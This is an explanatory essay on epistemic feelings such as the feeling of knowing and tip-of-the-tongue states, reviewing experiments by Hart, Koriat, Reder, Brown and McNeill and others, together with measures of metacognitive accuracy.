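# Epistemic feelings: how minds sense what they know, and whether language models do anything similar

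## What are epistemic feelings?

Epistemic feelings are experiences that concern one's own knowledge or thinking, such as the feeling that one knows a name or that an answer is right. A quiz contestant has one when she presses the buzzer before the answer has come to mind. On the British programme *University Challenge*, a player who waits until she has the answer will often lose the question to someone faster. In *How ‘feelings about thinking’ help us navigate our world*, Fernandez Velasco and Loev quote a former contestant, Tom Whyman, who described the moment as "a knowing that you're going to know". Psychologists call this the feeling of knowing, which is the sense that an answer is in memory although one has not retrieved it.

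Other names for epistemic feelings include metacognitive feelings and noetic feelings. Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own cognitive processes, so *Epistemic feelings, epistemic emotions* (Arango-Muñoz and Michaelian, 2014) defines epistemic feelings as feelings about one's own mental capacities and processes. This definition excludes hunger, anger and the feeling that it is going to rain. It includes feelings of knowing even when what a person feels they know is false. The contestant's feeling is about whether she can retrieve something, and what she retrieves may be false.

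The entry on metacognition in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science groups epistemic feelings by when they arise. Some come before an attempt to remember or solve something, or early in it. Familiarity is the sense of having encountered something before, whether or not one has. This group also includes the feeling of knowing and the tip-of-the-tongue state, the feeling that a word one cannot recall is about to come, which William James described in the nineteenth century. Other feelings arise during the attempt. The feeling of difficulty is the sense that a task is hard, and the feeling of error is the sense that something has gone wrong, for instance in a sum, though one cannot yet point to the mistake. Once there is a result, a person may have a feeling of rightness, the sense that a first, quick answer is correct. Confidence is a broader sense of how likely an answer is to be correct.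 The sense of understanding is the experience of having grasped something, and people can have this feeling even when they have not understood.

These feelings are often faint, and people may notice one before they know what it concerns. Arango-Muñoz and Michaelian describe a friend who left a railway station feeling uneasy and slightly sad. He gradually recognised this as a feeling of having forgotten something, but he didn't realise that his favourite hat was still on the train until he got out of the car.

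Researchers have not settled which feelings count as epistemic. In *Metacognitive Feelings*, Fernández Velasco and Loev (2024) list 23 candidates, including déjà vu, surprise and aesthetic experience, but acknowledge that some may overlap and others may not belong. Researchers also disagree about whether these feelings are emotions, perceptions or judgments.

### Feelings and judgments

People can estimate what they know without having a feeling about it. Koriat (2000), in *The Feeling of Knowing*, gives the example of a student who must answer eight out of twelve exam questions. To choose, she may consider how long she studied each topic and how recently she reviewed it. She may conclude that she can probably answer the question on one topic but not the one on another. This conclusion is a metacognitive judgment because she reached it deliberately, from reasons she could state.

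Suppose a student is asked to name a famous figure and feels that the name is on the tip of her tongue. She may spend longer on the question, as she might if she had judged from her study habits that she knew the answer, but here she has made no such inference. A few fragments of the name may have come to mind, and she usually cannot tell where they came from or whether they are correct. This is a metacognitive feeling, which arises automatically from the experience of trying to remember. In Koriat's account, the feeling and its effects on behaviour are conscious but its causes are not, which is why it seems to need no justification.

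The difference matters when a judgment or feeling is mistaken. If the student remembers that she skipped a lecture, she can revise a judgment that depended on her having attended it. A feeling has no premise to revise. She can still decide to disregard it, but that takes effort, and people do not always manage it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites an experiment in which people who already knew the solutions to some anagrams predicted how hard others would find them. When they had to do a second task at the same time, they could no longer discount the ease that came from knowing the solutions.

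Koriat concedes that the underlying division of the mind into an automatic and a controlled level is crude and would probably not survive strict testing. Most estimates presumably mix feeling and calculation, so a student who says she is "70% sure" may be reporting either one or some of each.

### Fluency as a cue

Most researchers now think that epistemic feelings, such as the student's feeling that she knows a name she can't recall, rest on cues. The most general cue is fluency, the ease or speed with which one perceives, retrieves or works something out. An earlier theory, by the psychologist Josef Hart, held that an internal monitor reads the memory directly.

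A feeling of familiarity can come from how easily we read a word. Reading a word once makes it easier to read again soon afterwards. At the second reading, a person unknowingly attributes this ease to having seen the word before, so it feels familiar. In this case the feeling is correct. But experimenters can also make a new word easier to process, by showing it just before the test too briefly for anyone to notice or by changing how it looks. People then attribute the ease to a past encounter in the same way, and falsely remember having seen the word.

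Ease affects judgement as well as memory. Wänke and Hansen (2015) report in *Relative Processing Fluency* that people like things better, and are more inclined to believe statements, when perceiving them feels easy. They distinguish this perceptual fluency from retrieval fluency, the ease with which things come to mind. Causes unrelated to the material can lower either one. Schwarz (2021) lists multitasking, lack of sleep and furrowing the brow, which makes recalling examples of one's own behaviour, producing arguments and recognising names all feel harder.

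An epistemic feeling is therefore only as reliable as the link between its cue and the truth. In ordinary life the link usually holds, since things that come to mind easily are more often right than wrong. But Koriat found conditions in which the more strongly people felt that they knew an answer, the less likely they were to know it. He regards such cases as exceptions, useful mainly because they show which cues produce the feeling.

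### The loop of monitoring and control

The standard account of what epistemic feelings are for comes from *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990), which divides cognition into two levels. At the object level, a person remembers, reads or reasons. The meta-level contains a model of how that work is going. Monitoring is the flow of information up from the object level, which updates the model. Control is the flow of information back down, which can start, continue or end a process. Nelson and Narens compare the two to listening and speaking on a telephone. Control alone provides no information about the object level, so a system that regulates its own thinking also needs monitoring.

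A student learning vocabulary, for example, starts by setting a standard for how well she thinks she needs to know the words for the test. After studying a word, she assesses how well she knows it and compares that with her standard. If she falls short, she studies the word longer, perhaps with a different method, and assesses herself again. Otherwise she moves on. Searching memory works similarly. She decides whether to search at all based on a quick feeling of knowing. If she finds nothing, she tries again or gives up, depending on how strong the feeling still is and how much she cares about the answer. Consistent with this, people who fail to produce an answer take longer to give up when their feeling of knowing is stronger.

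People can misjudge what they know and stop studying too early as a result. In one experiment, students were told to aim for a perfect score and studied each item until they were sure they would recall it. They later recalled 49% of the items. They appear to have stopped because they felt ready too soon, though Nelson and Narens add that the role of motivation needs more study.

### Two senses of "conscious"

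Nelson and Narens define monitoring as a flow of information, and their definition does not require any feeling. To ask what the feeling adds, we need the distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness that the philosopher Ned Block drew in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995). A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, and this felt quality is its phenomenal character. A state is access-conscious if its content is available for reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech.

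Block's main illustration is blindsight. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of the visual field, yet when an experimenter makes them guess whether a line there is vertical or horizontal, they guess well. Block argues that these patients lack both the experience of the line and the ability to use the information freely in reasoning. Because both are missing, the case cannot show that experience is what normally makes visual information usable.

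The same caution applies to epistemic feelings. The contestant's feeling of knowing is conscious in both senses, since it has a felt quality and she can report it and act on it. Her acting on it shows that the information is available to her, but not whether the felt quality affected what she did. Koriat thinks the experience matters because it gives a person some control over influences that would otherwise affect behaviour automatically. A sceptic can reply that availability alone would be enough for that control.

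A mind may also have an epistemic feeling in one sense but not the other. Fernández Velasco and Loev hold that an epistemic feeling can affect a person's experience even when she is unable to report it. In the opposite case, a mind would have a usable signal about its own reliability without any accompanying experience. Much of the debate about monitoring in animals, infants and language models is about whether such a signal could serve the same function as a feeling.

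### Measuring accuracy

Experimenters cannot observe a feeling, so they typically ask a person to answer a question and rate her confidence, then compare the ratings with whether the answers were correct. The rating is an imperfect measure of the feeling. Nelson and Narens point out that someone who has two good candidate answers but is allowed to give only one could report low confidence even though both feel strong. They treat people as instruments for measuring their own minds, and study the distortions in those measurements as much as the successes.

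Confidence ratings can be accurate in two ways. Calibration is how closely the ratings match the proportion of answers that are correct. When a well-calibrated person gives answers a rating of 70%, about 70% of them are right. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well the ratings distinguish a person's correct answers from her errors.

The traditional measure of sensitivity in memory research is the gamma correlation. To compute it, take every pair made up of one correct answer and one error. Count the pairs in which the correct answer received the higher confidence ($N_c$) and those in which the error did ($N_d$), and leave out ties. Then

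$$G = \frac{N_c - N_d}{N_c + N_d}$$

Gamma is +1 if correct answers always received more confidence than errors, 0 if confidence favoured neither, and −1 if errors always received more.

Calibration and sensitivity can diverge widely. Two imaginary people, Ruth and Daniel, each answer 100 open-ended questions and rate their confidence in each answer. Ruth says "80%" every time and gets 80 right. Daniel gets 50 right, and says "95%" whenever he is right and "85%" whenever he is wrong.

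| | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Average confidence | 80% | 90% |
| Overconfidence | none | 40 points |
| Pairs of one correct answer and one error | 1,600, all tied | 2,500, all in the right order |
| Gamma | undefined (0/0) | +1 |

Ruth is perfectly calibrated but has no sensitivity, because her ratings don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. However we reinterpret them, we can't tell which 20 answers to check. Daniel is badly overconfident but perfectly sensitive, so anyone who learned his habits could read "85%" as "wrong" and never be misled. Yet Ruth does better on the Brier score, a common overall measure that averages the squared gap between stated probability and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and she scores 0.16 to Daniel's 0.36 or so. Nelson and Narens cite an experiment that found a pattern like Daniel's,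 with perfect relative accuracy alongside overconfidence.

Gamma can also measure the relation between confidence and behaviour. Koriat describes an experiment in which students had to answer every question and rate their confidence, then chose which answers to volunteer under a scheme that rewarded accuracy. The gamma correlation between confidence and volunteering was .93 when they had picked their answers from a list and .97 when they had recalled them. The students relied almost completely on their confidence when deciding which answers to volunteer.

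Gamma is a flawed measure of sensitivity, however. Fleming and Lau (2014) warn in *How to measure metacognition* that it shifts with a person's general tendency to give high or low ratings, so two people who are equally good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones can receive different scores. Gamma also depends on the difficulty of the task. Someone guessing at random on a two-choice task is right half the time by luck, so her right and wrong answers don't differ in any way she could feel.

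The measure they prefer, meta-d′, takes account of this limit. It builds on d′, a standard measure of how well someone tells two kinds of stimulus apart. For any given d′, one can calculate how well an ideal judge's confidence would separate correct answers from errors. Meta-d′ comes from the reverse calculation. It is the d′ an ideal judge would need for their confidence to separate correct answers from errors as well as the person's did. The two numbers are in the same units, so one can divide meta-d′ by d′. A person with a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.4 has a ratio of 0.7, which means that she lost 30% of the evidence available for her decisions when she rated her confidence.

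Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 such measures on existing data. All 17 scores fell, as they should, when Rahnev lowered the confidence ratings on a few correct trials and raised them on a few errors. But gamma and meta-d′ on its own both rose steeply as the task became easier. Fleming and Lau had recommended meta-d′ partly because it seemed robust to people's general level of confidence, but Rahnev found that it rose moderately with that level, while gamma fell. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ removed most of the effect of task difficulty, though it overcorrected slightly. This ratio was also unstable from day to day, with a test–retest reliability of only 0.42 even with 400 trials. It is therefore better suited to comparing conditions within the same people than to ranking people by their self-knowledge.

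## How can people tell that they know an answer they cannot recall?

People who cannot recall a name can often predict whether they would recognise it. *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (Hart, 1965) reported the first experiments on this ability. Participants tried to answer general-knowledge questions from memory, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. When they could not recall an answer, they judged whether they would recognise it. They then took a multiple-choice test, where the options for the planet question were Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter.

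Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) point out that a multiple-choice test can reveal differences that a recall test hides. Someone who learned a fact but can't recall it and someone who never learned it may both leave a blank, but the first is more likely to pick the right option. In Hart's two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, participants predicted fairly accurately which answers they would recognise. *How Do We Know That We Know?* (Koriat, 1993) reviews many later experiments with the same result. The predictions are better than chance but far from perfect.

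### A monitor that reads memory directly

Hart proposed that memory has a monitor that detects whether an item is in storage even when the person cannot retrieve it. Such a monitor would be useful because retrieval is unreliable. The person could stop searching and look the answer up if the monitor signalled that it was missing, and would not waste time relearning it if the monitor signalled that it was there.

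The monitor could detect that an answer is in memory without finding the answer itself. Koriat illustrates this with the directory of a computer disk, which lists the names of the files so that a user can check whether a file exists without opening it. In the same way, the monitor could check a list of what memory contains before the search for the answer starts.

On this theory the feeling and the search are independent, so if the wrong name keeps coming to mind and blocks the search, the monitor should still detect the right one. The theory also easily explains why feelings of knowing are usually accurate, but it has more trouble explaining why they are sometimes wrong.

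The theory also influenced how psychologists ran their experiments. Suppose an experimenter asks a participant to name the tiny principality between France and Spain. If she says "Andorra", the experimenter usually moves on, but if she says "Liechtenstein", the experimenter asks how strongly she feels that she knows the answer. Koriat objects that she can tell from this question that she was wrong. Experimenters who use this procedure also assume that her feeling was about Andorra all along, when it may have been about Liechtenstein.

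### Familiarity of the question

The psychologist Lynne Reder proposed that people first judge the question. If its terms feel familiar, they expect to know the answer and start looking for it. This would explain how a quiz contestant can press the buzzer before recalling the answer. In Reder's experiments, people took considerably less time to decide whether they were likely to know an answer than to begin giving it.

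In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, Reder and Ritter (1992) tested the idea with arithmetic. Problems such as 23 × 27 came up repeatedly, so people gradually learned some of the answers. Each time, they had 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving the answer from memory and calculating it. Reder and Ritter made this deadline too short for anyone to find the answer before choosing. People had to start answering within 1.4 seconds if they chose to retrieve the answer and had 20 seconds if they chose to calculate it, but a fast, correct retrieval earned much more.

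People usually chose well, and could retrieve the answer when they said they could. But their choices depended more on how often they had seen the parts of a problem than on whether they knew its answer. After practising 25 + 39, for example, people became more likely to think they knew 25 × 39, even if they had never worked it out. They chose retrieval as often for a familiar problem with its operator switched as for the original.

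However, people may have mistaken the switched problem for the original and responded to a glimpse of the original's answer. Schunn, Reder and colleagues (1997), in *To Calculate or Not to Calculate*, tested this possibility by showing some problems often but rarely letting anyone answer them. On about five of every seven appearances, the screen went blank as soon as the person had chosen, so the problem became familiar but its answer did not.

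People still chose retrieval more often the more they saw the rarely answered problems. When total viewing time was the same, they chose retrieval about as often for these problems as for ordinary ones. Yet they knew the answers to the rarely answered problems only 9.6% of the time on average, compared with 25.9% for ordinary problems. This is hard to explain if people choose retrieval because they glimpse some answer.

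Experiments on word pairs also count against a direct monitor. In *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments* (Schwartz and Metcalfe, 1992), people either read the second word of each pair or generated it themselves. Generating the word made them more likely to recall it later but did not strengthen their feeling of knowing. People had also rated half of the first words for pleasantness beforehand, which strengthened their feeling that they knew the paired words but did not help them recall those words. A monitor with direct access to the stored word should have produced the opposite pattern. The results were less clear for general-knowledge questions, where earlier exposure to either the question's terms or the answer strengthened the feeling.

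### The source activation model

If the feeling of knowing comes before the answer, it is not obvious why people would need it, since they could just start looking for the answer. Schunn and colleagues address this with the source of activation confusion model, in which the feeling arises partway through retrieval and so requires little extra processing.

The model represents memory as a network of nodes for numbers, operators, whole problems and answers. Each node has a resting strength $B$ that depends on past exposure:

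$$B = c\sum_i t_i^{-d}$$

Here $t_i$ is the time since the $i$th exposure, and $c$ and $d$ are constants. Each exposure adds strength, which fades quickly at first and then more slowly. Seeing an item also briefly raises its activation above the resting level. In the simulations, the gap between activation and the resting level shrinks by 80% after each trial. A node with a resting level of 20 and an activation of 60 drops to 28 after one trial and to about 20 after three.

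When a person sees 23 × 31, activation spreads from the nodes for 23, 31 and the multiplication sign to the node for the whole problem. From there it can spread to the answer. The feeling of knowing depends on how active the problem node becomes, so it comes before the answer. If the activation is high enough, the person chooses to retrieve the answer and the search continues.

Now suppose she has practised 23 × 31 many times and sees 23 + 31. The two numbers still send activation to the node for the problem she practised. This may be enough to make her feel she knows the answer, although she has never added the two numbers.

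Paynter, Reder and Kieffaber (2009), in *Knowing we know before we know*, looked for signs of this process in the brain by recording electrical activity from the scalp during the arithmetic task. Of the 35 people who took part, nine never retrieved a correct answer in time and technical problems ruled out another seven, leaving 19 for the main comparison. Among problems that people had seen 11 to 20 times, Paynter and colleagues compared trials on which people retrieved the right answer with trials on which they chose to calculate.

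Two brain responses were stronger before correct retrievals, and both grew as problems became more familiar. One came 180 to 280 milliseconds after the problem appeared and was largest towards the front of the scalp. The other came at 300 to 550 milliseconds and was more central. Paynter and colleagues suggest that the early response reflects how easily people perceive the problem and that the later one corresponds to activation of the problem node. In the nine people who never retrieved an answer in time, neither response grew much with familiarity.

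The timing of these responses fits a feeling that comes before the answer, but the evidence that they produce the feeling is weaker. If they did, they should also have been stronger when people chose retrieval and then failed than when people chose to calculate. On moderately familiar problems, the responses did not differ between these two kinds of trial. But people averaged only 4.8 failed retrievals each, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

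### What comes to mind during the search

In Koriat's accessibility model, the failed search for an answer itself produces the feeling of knowing, so no separate monitor of memory is needed. Trying to recall a name often brings clues to mind, such as a few of its letters, a similar name or the place where one heard it. People cannot directly tell which of these clues are right, so their feeling of knowing depends on how much comes to mind and how easily. If nothing does, they expect not to recall the answer later either.

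Earlier experiments had found that people feel more strongly that they know something when they can recall correct fragments of it. Koriat argues that this finding explains little, because if people could tell which fragments were correct, we would still have to explain how. The accessibility model makes a distinctive prediction that wrong fragments should also strengthen the feeling.

To test this, Koriat had 30 students memorise 40 strings of four consonants, such as FKDR. Each string appeared for one second. The students then named the colours of words for 18 seconds, which kept them from rehearsing the letters. Next, they reported as many letters as they could. They earned a point for each correct letter but nothing on that trial if any letter was wrong, so they had little reason to guess. Finally, they rated their chance of picking out the string from among eight, and then tried to do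 so.

Students' ratings rose with the number of letters they reported, from 18% for none to 40% for two and 88% for four. When Koriat compared trials with the same number of correct letters, students who reported more wrong letters gave higher ratings in 19 of 20 comparisons but had worse recognition in 15 of 19. On two trials, students reported all four letters of the previous string, none of which were right, and their ratings averaged 90%.

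This pattern appears only when the number of correct letters stays the same. Across all trials, students who reported more wrong letters generally gave lower ratings, because wrong letters tended to replace correct ones.

### Why a signal blind to correctness can be accurate

The students' ratings still predicted which strings they would recognise, with an average gamma of .55. The number of letters they reported, right or wrong, predicted recognition about as well, with a gamma of .58, because 89% of the reported letters were right.

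A simplified example shows how much depends on that percentage. Suppose a person is asked 100 questions and feels that she knows the answer whenever any answer comes to mind. An answer comes to mind for 60 of them, and 48 of those answers are right. She then takes a multiple-choice test on the same questions, with four options each. She chooses the answer that came to mind if she had one, and guesses on the other 40, getting 10 right by luck. She is right on 80% of the questions she felt she knew and 25% of the rest, so her feeling is a useful guide.

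Now suppose that only 12 of the 60 answers are right and that the test includes her wrong answers among the options. She feels that she knows just as many answers as before, but she is now slightly less likely to choose the right one when she has that feeling than when she doesn't.

| | 48 of 60 answers right | 12 of 60 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Questions she feels she knows | 60 | 60 |
| Test score on those questions | 80% | 20% |
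| Test score on the other 40 | 25% | 25% |
| Gamma between feeling and score | +0.85 | −0.14 |

The accuracy of a person's feeling of knowing depends on what share of the answers that come to mind are right. A hard question can stump almost everyone without misleading them, as long as the few answers it brings to mind are correct.

In *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, Koriat (1995) calls a question deceptive if it brings more wrong answers to mind than right ones. When 36 students answered 95 general-knowledge questions, he found both deceptive questions and questions that mostly brought the right answer to mind. Only six students gave an original surname for Bob Dylan, but all six correctly wrote Zimmerman. Fourteen named a first Roman emperor, and none of them wrote the correct answer, Augustus.

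The gamma correlation between the students' feelings and their later recognition was .69 on questions that drew mostly right answers, but −.05 on the 37 deceptive questions. When students felt most sure that they would recognise the answer to a deceptive question, they gave themselves a 94% chance on average but were right only 31% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

Students who wrote down a wrong answer may have been confident in that answer. Koriat therefore looked at only the questions each student had left blank. The difference remained, with a gamma of .50 for the ordinary questions and −.05 for the deceptive ones. So other students' answers predicted whether a student's feeling would be accurate even when she had given no answer herself. Koriat's explanation is that the question brought similar clues to her mind, but too few for her to settle on an answer.

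In a second experiment, 30 students had only five seconds to judge their chance of choosing the right answer from two options. Koriat chose ordinary and deceptive questions that had drawn answers equally often in the first experiment, and added questions that drew very few answers. The predictions in this table exclude the few trials on which students wrote an answer within the five seconds.

| Type of question | Average predicted chance | Later test score |
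|---|---|---|
| Drew mostly right answers | 76% | 73% |
| Drew mostly wrong answers | 76% | 44% |
| Drew few answers | 59% | 45% |

Students felt equally sure about the ordinary and the deceptive questions, though they did far worse on the deceptive ones. Among the deceptive questions, stronger feelings went with worse recognition (gamma = −.18). Conflict between clues did not seem to weaken the feeling, since students were as confident about deceptive questions that had drawn four or more different wrong answers as about those that had drawn three or fewer.

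These results are hard to reconcile with Hart's monitor. Students scored below chance on the deceptive questions, so most of them probably did not have the right answers in memory. A monitor should have detected that the answers were missing and produced a weak feeling of knowing.

However, people do seem to have some indirect information about correctness. In the first experiment, students' ratings averaged 95% after right answers, 84% after wrong ones and 59% when they had no answer. Koriat suggests that the gap between right and wrong answers comes from ease, because right answers tend to come to mind faster, though a defender of direct access could also cite the gap as evidence. Earlier work had found this pattern with letters, but the 1995 experiment did not measure how quickly students found their answers.

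### Combining familiarity and accessibility

Familiarity or accessibility alone can explain a false feeling of knowing, but some cases seem to involve both. When Koriat asked Israeli students which US state Yale University is in, 42% named a wrong state and nobody named the right one. Those who gave no answer put their chance of recognising the right state at 45%, but only 8% succeeded. Another group was asked about the College of William and Mary, and they had no answers and felt that they did not know. Both questions have the same 50 possible answers, but only the familiar name, Yale, seems to have prompted people to consider any of them.

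Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, therefore proposed that the two cues work in sequence:

1. The familiarity of the question produces a quick first feeling.
2. If that feeling is weak, the person may stop and say that she does not know.
3. If it is strong enough, she searches her memory, and the amount that comes to mind then strengthens or weakens the feeling.
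4. Later still, she may consider what the clues actually mean and reason about whether she knows the answer.

The model predicts that what comes to mind matters mainly when the question is familiar. To test this, Koriat and Levy-Sadot wrote sets of four questions. One set was about who composed and who choreographed *Swan Lake* and a less familiar ballet, *The Legend of Joseph*. People can think of more composers than choreographers, so the questions about composers should bring more possible answers to mind. The accessibility model predicts that this will make people more confident, although someone reasoning carefully might be less confident with more possibilities to choose from.

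Forty students rated their chance of recognising each answer. Their ratings averaged 49% for familiar subjects and 33% for unfamiliar ones. They averaged 45% when there were many possible answers and 38% when there were few, a difference that was much larger for familiar subjects. The students then scored 28% on a four-choice test, close to chance. The same pattern appeared in eight sets of questions that none of them had answered correctly, so knowledge of the right answers is unlikely to have produced it.

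The model was less accurate about timing. It predicted that the number of possible answers would matter little if people had to respond before they could search. In a second experiment, some people had to decide as soon as they had read the question whether they would be able to choose the right answer. They took 2.2 seconds on average, including reading time, and still said yes to 48% of the questions with many possible answers and 35% of those with few. When another group responded in 1.7 seconds, the difference was smaller, with 55% against 48%.

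Koriat and Levy-Sadot conclude that some clues come to mind automatically as people read a question, before any deliberate search. This is plausible, but they added the idea after seeing the results. It also makes the two accounts harder to separate, because a familiar question usually brings more to mind. Response times in the second experiment still give some reason to keep the accounts separate. Familiar topics made people quicker to say yes, whereas having many possible answers tended to slow them down, whether they said yes or no.

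Some findings also fit the combined model poorly. In studies of word lists, people had weaker feelings of knowing when a cue had more words associated with it. In an experiment on tip-of-the-tongue states, the amount of available information mattered only when the cue was unfamiliar. Koriat and Levy-Sadot could not explain either result.

### Evidence from patients

Some patients are worse than healthy people at predicting whether they will recognise something they cannot recall. Paynter and colleagues cite one study of people with Alzheimer's disease and another of people with dysexecutive syndrome, which impairs planning and the control of behaviour. They attribute both results mainly to damage in the frontal lobes. The early brain response they recorded in their own study was also strongest towards the front of the head, although scalp recordings do not reliably show where in the brain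 a signal begins.

The Alzheimer's result has another possible explanation. The disease also damages memory, so more of what comes to patients' minds may be wrong. On Koriat's model, this would make their feelings of knowing less accurate even if they could still monitor their memories normally. Comparing patients with healthy people who recall equally accurate fragments could separate the two explanations. Testing how well patients judge answers they have already given would also help. If those judgments were normal, the damage would probably be specific to the feeling of knowing.

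## What is a tip-of-the-tongue state, and what does it do?

William James wrote that a name on the tip of one's tongue leaves an "intensely active" gap in consciousness. The gap seems to draw us in a particular direction, and if someone suggests a wrong name, we reject it at once. James added that the gaps left by different words feel different, although they might all seem empty.

Alan Brown (1991), in *A Review of the Tip-of-the-Tongue Experience*, found that people have the experience about once a week, often when trying to recall proper names, and more frequently as they age. About half the time, they find the word while the state lasts. The experience doesn't seem to depend on having a phrase for it. Shen, Friedman and colleagues (2022), in *Alpha Suppression Is Associated with the Tip-of-the-Tongue (TOT) State*, cite research in which speakers of Q'eqchi', a Mayan language with no expression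 for the state, recognised it immediately.

### Brown and McNeill's experiment

Roger Brown and David McNeill ran the first experiment on the state, reported in *The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon* (1966). They began by watching for it in themselves. When one of them was trying to remember the name of the street where a relative lived, he thought of Congress, Corinth and Concord. The name was Cornish. All four names start with "Co" and have two syllables, with the stress on the first. Several months of observing themselves and asking friends produced fewer than a dozen good cases, so they looked for a way to bring on the state.

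Brown and McNeill read definitions of 49 rare words, such as "sampan" and "nepotism", to 56 students at Harvard and Radcliffe. They told the students to raise their hands if they were in a tip-of-the-tongue state, meaning that they could not think of the word but felt sure that they knew it and that it was "on the verge of coming back". Students who raised their hands guessed the word's first letter and number of syllables, and listed any words that came to mind with a similar sound or meaning. The researchers then read out the word, and the students noted whether it was the one they had been looking for.

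The students reported 360 tip-of-the-tongue states. In 233 of these, they either accepted the word as the one they wanted or came up with their own. Brown and McNeill analysed only these 233, in which students had guessed the first letter correctly 57% of the time. Students searching for "sampan" thought of Saipan, Siam and sarong. As a rough baseline, Brown and McNeill used the words that students had listed as similar in meaning, such as "barge" and "houseboat", and only 8% of those shared a first letter with the missing word. Brown and McNeill concluded that people can recall the general form of a word before they recall the word itself.

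The experiment had no proper control, because students who were not in the state never guessed. Koriat and Lieblich (1974) collected guesses from people in and out of the state, and found that those in it did retrieve more partial information. Leaving out the other 127 states may have inflated the 57%, since a student who had guessed "s" may have been more willing to accept "sampan" as her word. But this cannot explain the whole result, because about 37% of all guesses would have been right even if every guess in those 127 states was wrong.

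### Two views of the state

On one view, the state is a partial failure of word retrieval. To say a word, a speaker first finds one with the right meaning and then finds its sounds. According to the transmission deficit model, which the psychologist Deborah Burke and colleagues tested in 1991, the state occurs when the first step succeeds but too little activation reaches the sounds. The connections between meaning and sound weaken with age, which would explain why older people have more of these states. Another possible explanation is that older people know more words. In *Context Got Your Tongue?*, Francisco-Andres (2026) found that older adults reported more tip-of-the-tongue states than younger ones but also answered more questions correctly.

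Some of the best evidence for this view comes from an experiment by Lori James and Burke, which Francisco-Andres describes. When people could not answer a question, the researchers gave them words that shared sounds with the answer. These words helped people recall the answer only if they were in a tip-of-the-tongue state. This makes sense if they had already found the word and lacked only its sounds.

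On the other view, the state is a feeling that comes from inference based on cues. Schwartz (2006) argues in *Tip-of-the-tongue states as metacognition* that we should distinguish the feeling that a word is temporarily inaccessible from the inaccessibility itself. Someone may fail to recall a word she knows without feeling that it is close. A familiar question or related information that comes to mind may also make her feel that a word is close when it is not in her memory at all.

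The state is an unreliable sign that people know the answer. Cleary, McNeely-White and colleagues (2020), in *The Tip-of-the-Tongue State as a Form of Access to Information*, asked 102 students general-knowledge questions and later had them choose each answer from four options. For questions they had failed to answer, the students chose correctly 55% of the time after a tip-of-the-tongue state and 42% of the time otherwise. If they either recognised the answer or guessed at random, they recognised it after about 40% of the states and 23% of the other failures. Some of the remaining states may have been about a different word that the student did know, but probably not all.

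The two views partly address different questions, because explaining why a word fails to come does not explain why it feels close. But they conflict over whether that feeling comes from partial access to the word.

### Is the partial recall an illusion?

If partial access produces the feeling, people in the state should know more about the missing word. Huebert and colleagues (2023) tested this in a series of experiments. Scientific American's *That Tip-of-the-Tongue Feeling May Be an Illusion* reports that college students tried to answer 80 general-knowledge questions with one-word answers. When they failed, they said whether they were in a tip-of-the-tongue state and gave any partial information they had, such as the word's first letter, sound or number of syllables.

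Students in a tip-of-the-tongue state volunteered information more often, five times as often in one experiment, but that information was no more likely to be right. Oliver and Humphreys (2019), in *Phonological Interlopers Tend to Repeat When Tip-of-the-Tongue States Repeat*, found a similar difference in how much people report. Their participants gave information about a word's sound on 34% of trials when they were in the state and 7% when they said they did not know the word.

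Cleary and Schwartz (2025), in *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, explain why most earlier studies found that people guess better about a missing word when they are in a tip-of-the-tongue state. Those studies divided the number of correct guesses by the number of questions rather than by the number of guesses. Suppose people guess a first letter in 50 out of 100 tip-of-the-tongue states and in 10 out of 100 other failures to recall a word, and that one guess in ten is right. They would get five letters right in the tip-of-the-tongue states and one in the other failures, so they would seem to know five times as much in the state, even though their guesses were equally accurate in both cases.

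Huebert and colleagues also made students guess the first letter whether or not they felt they knew it, which removed the difference in willingness to answer. Averaged over several experiments, guesses were right about 11% of the time in a tip-of-the-tongue state and 8% otherwise. Yet students thought their guess was right 58% of the time in the state and only 7% otherwise. In another experiment, students had a similar illusion of remembering a contextual detail.

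These results suggest that the feeling often comes first and prompts people to search for the word, and that the search produces fragments they mistake for memories of it. Cleary, the study's senior author, suggests that the familiarity of the question may trigger the feeling.

The 11% is still far below Brown and McNeill's 57%. One likely reason is that Brown and McNeill scored only states in which students turned out to know the word, whereas the newer figure seems to include answers that students had never known. Partial recall may be real when the word is in memory and illusory otherwise. Researchers could test this by comparing guesses in and out of the state, using only words that people later recognise.

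### Curiosity and risk

A feeling that is often wrong can still be useful if it makes people look for answers that are within reach. In *The tip-of-the-tongue state and curiosity*, Metcalfe, Schwartz and Bloom (2017) read 82 general-knowledge questions to 46 students and gave them five seconds to answer each one. The students then said whether they were in a tip-of-the-tongue state and whether they wanted to see the answer later. Students in a pilot study had often asked to see every answer, so Metcalfe and colleagues told these students that they could see at most 10% of them.

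Students asked to see 44% of the answers when they were in a tip-of-the-tongue state and 18% when they were not. This was partly because they rarely reported the state after a correct answer, when they had little reason to be curious. But the difference remained when they had given no answer (45% against 24%). It also remained when their answer was correct (24% against 3%), presumably because they were unsure of it.

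People may not know that the state has this effect. Metcalfe and colleagues asked 127 other people when they had the strongest urge to Google an answer. Only 25% chose the tip-of-the-tongue state, while 39% chose being sure they did not know. The survey isn't conclusive, because an urge to use a search engine is not quite the same as wanting to see the answer in an experiment.

Metcalfe and colleagues conclude that the feeling drives people to seek information. However, they recorded when the state occurred rather than inducing it. A student who likes mythology may have more tip-of-the-tongue states about it and also be more curious about the answers. Even if the state causes curiosity, the information that an answer is close might be enough to cause it, whatever the state feels like.

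People also take more risks when they are in the state. In a second experiment, Cleary and colleagues let students who could not recall an answer choose whether to see four options, gaining a point if they picked the right one and losing a point if they didn't. Students gambled 96% of the time in the state and 50% of the time otherwise.

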